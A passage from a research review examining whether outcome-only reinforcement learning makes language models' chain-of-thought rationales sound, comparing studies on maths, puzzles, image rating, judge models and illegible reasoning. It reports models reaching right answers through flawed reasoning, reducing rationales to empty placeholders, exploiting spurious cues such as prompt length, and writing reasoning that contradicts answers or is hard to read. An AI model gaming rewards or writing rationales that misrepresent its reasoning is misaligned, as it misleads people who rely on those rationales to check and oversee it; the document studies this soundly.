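The value of D depends on a judge model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which receives the problem and the response but no reference solution. It is instructed to look for missing steps and for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, then answer yes or no. Wen and colleagues ran the judge three times on each rationale and combined the verdicts using three alternative rules. The table shows each rule's effect for a hypothetical judge that makes independent errors and passes 90% of sound rationales and 30% of flawed ones on a single check.

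| Rule | Verdicts needed | Sound rationales passed | Flawed rationales passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-correct | At least one "yes" | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Majority-correct | At least two | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All-correct | All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

The any-correct rule is less likely to reject sound rationales, and the all-correct rule is less likely to accept flawed ones, so together they give a range. The true range is probably wider, because the same model makes all three checks and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

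CoT-Pass@K also keeps some of Pass@K's weakness at large K, since a single wrongly approved rationale can make a question count as solved. Suppose a model guesses the right answer 50 times in 1,024 attempts and never reasons soundly. Even under the all-correct rule, which passes 2.7% of flawed rationales, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the 50 passes. This error favours the model that guesses more. The opposite error, rejecting a sound rationale, hurts a model that has only one or two sound solutions to a question. On hard problems, base models may both guess more and have few sound solutions, so judge errors could either hide or exaggerate an improvement.

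### Qwen2.5-32B before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B. Another team had trained the second model from the first using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on about 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers. As Yue and colleagues had also found, the base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K and sometimes overtook it. On two of the five benchmarks, the pattern was different under CoT-Pass@K.

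| Benchmark | Largest K | CoT-Pass@K | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | Trained model clearly ahead at every K | Questions appeared after the base model's training data ended |
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | Trained model clearly ahead at every K | Base model often guesses |
| AMC23 | 1,024 | Little difference with many attempts | Questions are easy, or the base model has seen them |
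| MATH-500 | 128 | Little difference with many attempts | Same as for AMC23 |
| Minerva | 128 | No improvement | Physics and free-form answers differ from the training problems |

One AIME 2024 question shows the kind of guess that the metric removes. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin and got the correct answer, 480. The square actually has BD² = 960, so the answer was right only because the second mistake halved that value.

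Wen and colleagues read responses to questions where Pass@K was slightly above zero but CoT-Pass@K was zero, and agreed with the judge's rejections. This is good evidence that the base model guesses. But the gap also depends on the rationales the judge approved, which the inspection they describe did not cover. They acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write rationales in which this judge can't find errors.

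The AIME result also seems to depend on the starting model. Another team trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with answer rewards, starting from the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The trained model had no clear lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 or 2025 at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that the starting model already had most of the skills that such training can provide. If they are right, the 32-billion-parameter model may have improved largely by gaining skills that distillation also provides.

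Lucky guesses cannot explain the whole dispute, because findings also conflict in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the trained ones in programming. Wen and colleagues found that one trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and that another, Skywork-OR1-7B, stayed ahead on the one version they used to test it. Differences in training and in the choice of problems probably matter as well.

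### Soundness during a training run

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training to see when reasoning improves. Their model reached about 44% on AIME 2024, below the original team's result of over 50%. At each stage of training, they calculated the share of right answers whose rationale the judge approved. This share is D/C for a question with C right answers, D of which have an approved rationale.

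The approved share began to rise within the first 20 steps (16 model updates each). It rose both on questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts and on those it had always got wrong. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 also improved early, so the change was not limited to the training questions. From about step 180, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, but the approved share rose only slowly, to a median of about 0.7 at step 400.

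Ding and colleagues found less improvement on problems from the same DAPO collection. They first used Qwen3-32B to judge correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Before any further training, 20% to 40% of these answers were flawed positives.

They then sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly, treating a low success rate as an early stage of learning and a high one as a late stage. Flawed positives were common at the early stage and much rarer at the late one. But this compares hard questions with easy ones, and a model can reason better on easy questions without having learned anything. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

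Sound reasoning can become more common even if the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning stays constant. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and that share stays at 30% throughout training, answers that are both correct and soundly reasoned rise from 28% to 56% of all answers.

| Out of 100 responses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound rationale | 28 | 56 |
| Right answer, flawed rationale | 12 | 24 |
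| Wrong answer | 60 | 20 |

The numbers of sound solutions and flawed positives both double during training. A right answer is therefore no better evidence of a sound rationale than it was before.

Judge errors may account for part of the 30% in both experiments. The two teams also used different models and judges, so it is unclear why the approved share rose in one run and stayed level in the other.

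### Some problems improve and others do not

An average can hide large differences between problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) looked at MATH problems that Qwen2.5-0.5B initially answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Across three training runs, the model consistently learned 25.6% of these problems. Another 30.2%, which Chen and colleagues call unlearnable, stayed below 10% accuracy even though the model sometimes answered them correctly and received a reward.

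GPT-5-mini rated rationales that reached correct answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Ratings rose substantially early in training on the problems the model learned. On the unlearnable problems, ratings started lower and stayed low for many of them, so the gap between the two groups widened.

In one of these low-quality rationales, the model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. It described the region as a flat square, with some corners at negative coordinates. It calculated the square's area as 16² = 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got 32. The answer is correct, but the region is a triangular prism with a base of area 8 and a height of 4.

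Chen and colleagues tried giving the model more right answers to learn from on each unlearnable problem, and also tried training it on correct solutions from another model, but neither closed the gap. They found that right answers to these problems push the model's parameters in directions that have little in common with those from other problems. Progress on other problems therefore helps little with these, and whatever shortcut produced the right answer does not carry over to other problems.

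With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems jumped while accuracy on held-out problems fell, so the model may have been memorizing answers. But the study used small models, and a stronger one might learn many of these problems.

### Training a new model on the rationales

Wen and colleagues also tested rationales without the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on responses to the DAPO training questions from the base model, from steps 0 to 20 of training, from steps 180 to 200, or from the finished DAPO-Qwen-32B. If later rationales are better, a model trained on them should do better on new problems.

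Models trained to imitate rationales from later stages of outcome-only training had higher Pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 2025. Imitating the finished model's rationales gave about the same Pass@1 as the finished model's own. This is strong evidence that outcome-only training changes the rationales in a way that other models can learn from.

The improvement is weaker evidence that the rationales become more valid, because it generally appeared even when the fine-tuning used only rationales that the judge had marked as incorrect. Wen and colleagues suggest that these late rationales are better overall despite some wrong steps. The judge may also have rejected many sound rationales, or the new models may have learned useful habits, such as checking a result, from arguments that contained errors. Puduppully and colleagues' small models likewise benefited from rationales with scrambled openings, which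 are clearly invalid.

### Two studies of the same small model disagree

Two teams trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and examined its reasoning. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that trace coherence improved, which they define as the absence of identifiable errors in a rationale. They distinguish this from validity, which requires the whole argument to be logically sound.

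GPT-4o translated each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements and inferences, and tagged any errors. A "false premise" is a misreading of the problem, and a "false rule" is a wrong operation or a missing step that the answer needs. The other two tags cover arithmetic mistakes and badly formatted answers. In one example from the instructions, Alice pays nine times Bob's $6,000 for 3,600 acorns. The response calculates the $54,000 total and gives the correct price of $15 per acorn, but it gets a "false rule" tag because it doesn't show the division.

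On problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. However, the scoring rule counts every wrong answer as incoherent, so the base model would have scored 0% on these problems however well it reasoned. On problems that both models got right, which allow a fairer comparison, the trained model scored consistently higher than the base model, reaching up to 96%.

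The larger problem is the judge's accuracy. Samineni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on responses that people had labelled, 25 for each of the four error types and 100 with no error. It was right on 57.8% of them, compared with 50% for a judge that never reported an error. Some of the low accuracy comes from missed formatting errors, because the translation into logic tends to lose the formatting. Samineni and colleagues also say in the abstract that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. Their measure can't show that, because it never credits coherent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

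Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a lower rate of valid rationales after outcome-only training. They compared the outcome reward with a process reward (the share of a response's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution) and with mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions, but the validity of rationales on only 45. A rationale counted as valid if it had no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

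| Training reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Average difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

The paper reports a measure named CoT-Pass@1, but it is ordinary accuracy, with no check of the rationale. The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret, because the base model's 33.1% comes from a test in which it answered without reasoning first.

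On 45 questions, the fall from 56% to 40% means seven fewer valid traces, which could easily be chance. The fall to 22% with the process-only reward is too large to dismiss in the same way. It also conflicts with the abstract's claim that process-only training gave higher step validity. The process-only reward was for matching individual calculations, which does not require the steps to form an argument, and the model often wrote long rationales that repeated steps or contradicted earlier ones.

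The two studies are hard to reconcile. If training raises accuracy and makes the rationales behind right answers more coherent, the share of valid traces should normally rise. One team's judge was unreliable and the other team used only 45 questions, so neither result is strong evidence about the direction of the change.

### New solutions or better use of old ones?

The Pass@K dispute is about whether training adds new solutions. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined this in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All had started from models that already wrote long rationales. With eight responses per problem, Yang divided each model's change in accuracy into three parts:

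- **Finishing:** the model gives an answer before it runs out of tokens.
- **Reliability:** the model is right more often when it does finish.
- **Reach:** the model solves problems that the starting model finished but got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse.

Under tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change on physics and MATH-500 problems together. Comparing models under such a limit can therefore make shorter rationales look like better reasoning. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. On recent competition maths, when the starting model finished at least 90% of its responses, reliability added 8.1 percentage points on average and finishing subtracted 1.1. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four maths and physics sets.

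To find out why the trained model was more reliable, Yang took 40 physics problems that it answered correctly more often than the starting model did. One language model identified the step that made the trained model's response right and the starting model's wrong, and another looked for that step in the starting model's other responses. On 12 problems, the responses differed only in the form of the answer or in grading. On the rest, the first model found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's responses. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a response but did not follow it through and got the answer wrong.

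This suggests that the trained models carry good steps through to the end more reliably. It doesn't show that their whole rationales are valid, because a response can contain the decisive step and still have a gap elsewhere. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours, but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, so they could check each move against a known correct answer instead of relying on judge models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and finally with GRPO. The reward was 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

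On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred. The model had not trained on these test puzzles, so habits that earned rewards elsewhere apparently carried over to positions where they fail.

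The discovery of unlikely moves is compatible with Yue and colleagues' results. A move with a 4% probability has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, so in a test with large K it would count as something the model could already find. In Shen and colleagues' larger models, Pass@1 rose while Pass@16 stayed nearly flat.

In their reasoning traces, the models also proposed better moves for both players and considered more alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. A chess trace is a list of moves, so it has no equivalent of an unjustified claim in a proof. Shen and colleagues also trained a language model on mathematics, but examined only how its accuracy depended on pretraining, so the results about moves may not carry over to mathematical reasoning.

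### The overall result for mathematics

Outcome-only training probably increases the number of mathematical responses that have both a right answer and a sound rationale. Wen and colleagues' measurements suggest this. It also follows from Ding and colleagues' results, because accuracy rose while the share of flawed rationales stayed level. Both inferences hold only if the judge did not become more lenient as the model's writing changed.

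There is less agreement about whether right answers become more likely to rest on sound reasoning. The share of right answers whose reasoning was approved rose in Wen and colleagues' run but not in Ding and colleagues', and Chen and colleagues found that the change depended on the problem. Uesato and colleagues' human raters also found no significant change when outcome-based training followed supervised fine-tuning. Flawed positives remained common in all these experiments, as one would expect when they earn the same reward as sound solutions.

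The claim with the narrowest support is that training lets a model soundly solve problems it previously could not. The evidence comes mainly from one pair of models and two years of AIME questions, and Yang found very little such improvement in models that could already reason at length.

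## Where has outcome-only training left rationales worse?

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages many wrong steps. Other tasks lack this link. If a model can find the right answer whatever it writes first, α equals β in Wen and colleagues' theorem, and the reward neither favours nor discourages a sound rationale. Most reports of rationales getting worse come from such tasks, including logic puzzles, questions about images and comparisons between two responses.

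### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of the models' rationales before and after training. The first, causal importance, is how much a model's answer depends on its rationale. The second, sufficiency, is whether a reader can get an answer from the rationale without seeing the question.

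To measure causal importance, the team cuts a rationale after each token, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability of the answer it originally gave. If this probability is pₖ after the first k tokens and p_T after the full rationale of T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and any other answer, so the formula is short:

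JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table shows two hypothetical models that answer £17 to the question about Ana's pens. To keep the sum short, the table uses four cuts instead of one per token.

| Share of the rationale available | Probability of £17, first model | Probability of £17, second model |
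|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Causal importance** | **0.37** | **0.002** |

The first model needs its rationale to reach the answer. The second model's confidence in its answer was already 90% after a quarter of its rationale, and the rest made almost no difference.

Measuring sufficiency requires a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the rationale. The verifier then follows the rationale to reach an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The rationale scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

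Neither measure tests validity. Suppose a rationale for the 16/64 problem reads "In 16/64, strike out the sixes". The verifier should get 1/4 with or without the question, so this invalid rationale would score 1. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, because a rationale can score 1 with necessary steps missing. The measure can also be too strict with a short rationale that relies on the question for its numbers. "Divide the top and bottom by 16" is valid, but without the question the verifier has no fraction to divide, so this rationale would probably score 0.

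Causal importance doesn't measure soundness either, since a model can depend heavily on a bad argument. It also depends on when the model reaches its answer. Suppose a model works out its answer in the first tenth of the rationale, raising the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, and spends the rest checking it. The rationale's causal importance is only about 0.07, although the first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues interpret values close to zero as a sign that the model had effectively decided before it started writing, but a value of 0.07 doesn't establish that.

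A high causal importance score can also be misleading, because a model may depend on having some text before the answer without depending on what the text says. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide when to act and when to abstain, found that tests which disturb a rationale mostly measure the effect of its format. Replacing the rationale with filler would separate the effect of having text from the effect of its content, but the causal importance score doesn't include this control.

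### Results on 40 puzzles

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate problems and score the answers. They include number-grid rotations, small sudokus, and questions about family relationships and geometry. Yu and colleagues chose tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, got some answers right before training, but not too many. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, with eight responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens for each rationale.

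Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. These counts alone don't show a general decline, because each measure would fall on about 20 tasks if training had no consistent effect and the scores drifted randomly. Yu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between repeated runs on the same task.

The rationales themselves are stronger evidence that something went wrong. On the small sudokus, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave an answer without deducing anything. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder the prompt had used to show where the reasoning should go.

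Tasks that scored low before training tended to score low afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. One would expect this if outcome rewards can only reinforce what a model already writes.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy went up by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, the change in accuracy correlated with the change in sufficiency (0.57) but not significantly with the change in causal importance (0.17).

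Yu and colleagues tested whether the model needed its rationales by training it again on the same tasks but making it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote rationales was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure had ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. So the empty rationales appeared mostly on tasks where writing them didn't improve accuracy. The model could learn to answer these tasks directly, and it received the same reward whether it wrote a careful derivation or a placeholder.

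This explains why training didn't improve the rationales, but it doesn't fully explain why some of them shrank to a sentence. One possible cause is that GRPO usually divides each response's contribution by its length, which gives each token in a short correct response more weight than a token in a long one. However, Yu and colleagues also tried DrGRPO, a variant without this division, on five tasks, and the rationales were much the same.

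With 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended with low scores for both causal importance and sufficiency. With 7 billion, sufficiency generally improved, but causal importance was still close to zero on some tasks. None of these models had learned to write long rationales before the experiment, so the collapse may be less common in models that have.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, which agrees with the other evidence of gains in mathematics. But the rationale they present as an example of the improvement reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The question asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model describes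 a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 and also gets 4.5. The calculation is detailed enough for a verifier to repeat and reach the correct answer, even though the shape is wrong.

Another of the paper's examples is unreliable because the main text and an appendix contradict each other. The main text reports that Qwen2.5-3B's scores rose on advanced geometry, but the appendix reports that both scores fell. In the appendix, the rationale from the start of training explains how to find the point where a triangle's altitudes meet. By the end of training, the rationale just says to use the formula and includes no calculation.

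The paper is therefore good evidence that a model can become more accurate while its rationale becomes an empty formality. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, since the team chose the tasks partly for the starting accuracy of one small model. Both measures improved when the team fine-tuned the model on good rationales first or directly rewarded higher scores on those measures.

### Images: better rationales that matter less

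A model that answers questions about an image can base its answer on the image, its rationale or both. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, separated these influences in Qwen2.5-VL models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that rate image quality. Each model wrote a rationale and then gave a score, and the reward depended only on how well its scores matched average human ratings.

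The main test swapped rationales between images. For example, a model saw a sharp photograph with the rationale it had written for a blurred one, then gave a score. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the model ranks the images in the same order as people do and 0 means no relation. The images come from KADID-10k, a set of artificially distorted photographs that also supplied the training images.

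| Model | Own rationale | Swapped rationale: correlation with ratings of the image shown | Swapped rationale: correlation with ratings of the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models followed the swapped text and practically ignored the image. After training, the smaller model mostly followed the image, while the larger one still gave more weight to the text.

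But the rationales had also become more informative. When the untrained 7B model was given rationales that the trained one had written for the same images, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. For the 32B model, it rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The trained 7B model did almost as well with the untrained model's rationales as with its own (0.88 compared with 0.89), so the better rationales made little difference to its performance.

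Whether this is worse depends on what the rationale is for. Ignoring a description of the wrong picture makes the score more accurate, but someone who reads the rationale to find out why an image got a low score has less reason to trust it. Even the untrained models didn't need a description, since replacing the rationale with filler hardly changed either model's performance and slightly improved the untrained 7B model's. The swap test therefore shows how easily a wrong rationale misleads a model, not how much the model needs a correct one.

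Li and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to use irrelevant cues under this reward. They added a neutral sentence to the prompt, repeating it eight times for most high-quality training images and including it once for most low-quality ones. When the test images followed the same pattern, the model's correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a model trained with the sentence lengths shuffled. When the pattern was reversed, the first model's correlation fell to 0.59, while the shuffled model's was 0.83. The first model had partly learned to judge an image by the length of the prompt, and the reward could not discourage this.

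In other image tasks, the rationale and the answer can contradict each other. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested models on simple visual questions, such as how many objects there are or which way something faces. A judge model compared each rationale's conclusion with the final answer. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose, but the rationale and the answer disagreed more often. The paper calls this a loss of faithfulness, but it measures only whether the rationale and the answer agree, which is a kind of coherence.

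An outcome reward does not penalise a rationale that contradicts the final answer. If the rationale has the car facing left but the answer is "right", the response still gets full reward as long as "right" is correct. The judge's task was also unusually easy, since it only had to compare two statements. Three judge models agreed on more than 90% of cases in the test sets.

Zhao and colleagues also examined five publicly released models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They started some rationales with a false statement about the image. Many of the correct answers that followed came after rationales that supported a different answer, and the models that best resisted the false statements were also the most inconsistent. One of the five, ViGoRL-Spatial, was more accurate on all five main test sets when the researchers replaced its reasoning with an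 uninformative sentence. Closed commercial models made similar mistakes, but their rationales agreed with their answers more often and sometimes pointed out the misleading text. Training models to reason about images therefore does not inevitably cause the decline, although the developers of the closed models may have rewarded more than the answer.

### Reasons for preferring one response to another

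Developers also use outcome-only training to build judge models. The judge reads two responses, gives its reasons and picks one, and is rewarded if people preferred the same response. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affects the judge's reasons.

They started from 1,000 pairs of responses for which human experts had explained their preferences. GPT-5 divided each explanation into separate specific criticisms, such as "Response A exceeds the 100-character limit", and dropped vague remarks. The judge under test lists five reasons. Another model then matches the two lists, using each reason at most once, and gives each match a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it captures the human criticism. The result is a measure called rationale consistency:

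rationale consistency = average over all pairs of (total score of the best matching / number of human reasons)

In one pair, a user wants advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. The experts preferred response B to response A. They criticised A for never mentioning the name, using hashtags and being too long, and B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini found none and scored 0. o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters, without checking their length. Across the benchmark, the two models picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

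Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding only the choice. The choices improved during training, as they did for a model also rewarded for its reasons. But rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on the main benchmark and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of creative writing.

The reasons also became more generic. The share that cited specific evidence in the responses fell from 93.6% before training to 45.4% after it. Many of the others were remarks like "the code has a logical error", which doesn't locate the error, or "Response B is more detailed". In the paper's preprint, Wang and colleagues also report that the share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. They suspect that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it.

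Rationale consistency measures agreement with what the experts wrote, not logical validity. A judge that finds a real error the experts missed gets no credit for it, and the benchmark keeps only criticisms, so accurate praise doesn't count either. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The loss of specific evidence is more worrying, because a reader can check a claim about a particular line of code but not a claim that the code is somehow wrong. A model classified the reasons, but a few misclassifications could not explain a fall from 93.6% to 45.4%.

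The paper describes right choices made for wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. These experiments don't test for hidden goals. A simpler explanation is that the reward depended on a choice between two options, and superficial cues such as length and format often predicted that choice.

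### Verifiers that learned to find errors

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar method but got the opposite result. They also trained models to assess other models' work, in this case solutions to maths problems. The verifier writes a rationale, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only this last prediction affects the reward.

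The team trained the verifiers on 3,200 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. Training raised the F1 score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus each scored about 79 with prompting alone. The 4-billion-parameter Thinking model therefore located errors better than these much larger models, although it was trained without labels for individual steps.

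Part of the gain may come from learning what the task requires. Before training, the thinking model scored 52.1 on grade-school problems but 70.1 on harder MATH problems, which suggests that the mathematics was not its main difficulty. Getting better at maths does not explain the gain alone. When Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead, its F1 stayed about the same, at 62.8.

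They explain the improvement with an inequality from information theory. Let Z be the verifier's rationale, Y the true labels of the steps, D whether the final answer is correct, and R the model's internal representation before it starts writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left-hand side is the information the rationale adds about which steps are right. H(D | R) is the verifier's uncertainty about the answer before it writes anything, e is its error rate after writing, and h(e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to that rate. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even given the true label of every step.

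Suppose half the solutions are correct and the verifier does no better than chance before writing the rationale, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If it reaches 90% accuracy after writing, h(e) is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine whether the answer is correct, the last term is 0, and the rationale must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if the verifier were already 89% accurate before writing, H(D | R) would be only 0.5 bits, and the guaranteed minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

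The inequality also helps explain why Wang and colleagues saw a decline. A preference between two advertisements doesn't follow from a fixed list of flaws the way a wrong answer follows from a wrong step, so the last term is large. Superficial cues also reveal part of the answer in advance, which makes the first term small. The two studies also measured different things. A first wrong step has a definite location, whereas two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons.

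Fan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When an AI agent fails at a task that involves using tools, the cause is often something it didn't do, so no step is obviously wrong. On these tasks, accuracy in finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. When the verifier had to output labels without a rationale, training raised its F1 on the maths problems by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

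Outcome-only training does not always improve rationales, even in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting whether answers were correct, but its F1 score peaked early in training and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it found a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions without locating the mistake. A version that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's rationales improved on both measures and then levelled off.

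F1 also doesn't measure whether the verifier's own rationale is sound. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the trained Instruct model's output for 60 solutions. The model found the first error in 47 cases but explained it inaccurately in 9 of those, which makes those 9 flawed positives too. Without the same check on the model before this training, we can't tell whether its explanations got better or worse.

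### Does outcome-only training make rationales illegible?

Some models write rationales that people struggle to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied the legibility of rationales from 14 reasoning models. All but the Claude models tended to write passages that neither people nor judge models could easily follow, then return to clear prose for the final answer. Legibility was worse on harder questions.

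Jose's evidence on whether the illegible text is useful is mixed. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its rationale, accuracy fell by 53%. But when it answered the same question repeatedly, the more legible responses were no more or less likely to be correct. Cutting up the rationale may itself have caused part of the drop in accuracy, a problem *Why2Speak* also found in tests of causal importance.

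The comparison cannot show that outcome rewards caused the problem, because the 14 models also differ in their pretraining data, their fine-tuning and any steps their developers took to keep the text readable. Experiments that change only the training can test this better. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems can make its solutions harder to check. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* also reports a fall in legibility after training for correct answers alone. Both results support a causal effect, but neither involves text as extreme as the worst from released models.

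That text comes mainly from OpenAI's o3, which sometimes repeats words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" with no apparent meaning. Researchers disagree about what it implies. Some argue that meanings drift by default under outcome-only training, because nothing in the reward keeps the text close to ordinary English. They cite R1-Zero, and rationales o3 wrote before its safety training, in which familiar words had already taken on new meanings. The long repetitions seem to have appeared mostly after safety training, so outcome rewards may not have caused the strangest passages.

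Others reply that o3 is an exception. Many later models from other developers have had extensive reinforcement learning and still write fairly ordinary, if terse, English or Chinese. On this view, legibility depends mostly on the kind of text a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. Some of the abbreviations in DeepSeek-V3.2's rationales save no space. It shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. That looks more like an imitation of people's hasty notes than an efficient new language.

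The first group answers that legible models are weak evidence against drift, because their developers may have trained the rationales to be readable. Anthropic has said that it did this for some earlier Claude models, and later ones learned from those models' rationales. The objection is fair, but if illegible models count as evidence for drift and legible ones can always be explained by undisclosed training, no released model could count as evidence against it.

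DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 offer a partial test, because the company described how it trained both. It gave R1 readable examples to imitate, partly to fix the problems it had seen in R1-Zero. On Jose's scale, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30. Either the examples helped less than DeepSeek believed, or the scale misses much of what makes a rationale readable. Some researchers who have read many of R1's rationales find them easy to follow and doubt its score.

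## What does contaminated data do to reinforcement learning?

A model that has memorised the answer to a training problem can earn the reward without reasoning well. Many public maths problems are on the web with their solutions, and researchers disagree about how much memorisation explains some striking results of reinforcement learning.

### Seen test problems, seen training problems and wrong labels

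If a model read a test problem during pretraining, its score on that problem partly measures memory, even when every problem used in reinforcement learning was new to it.

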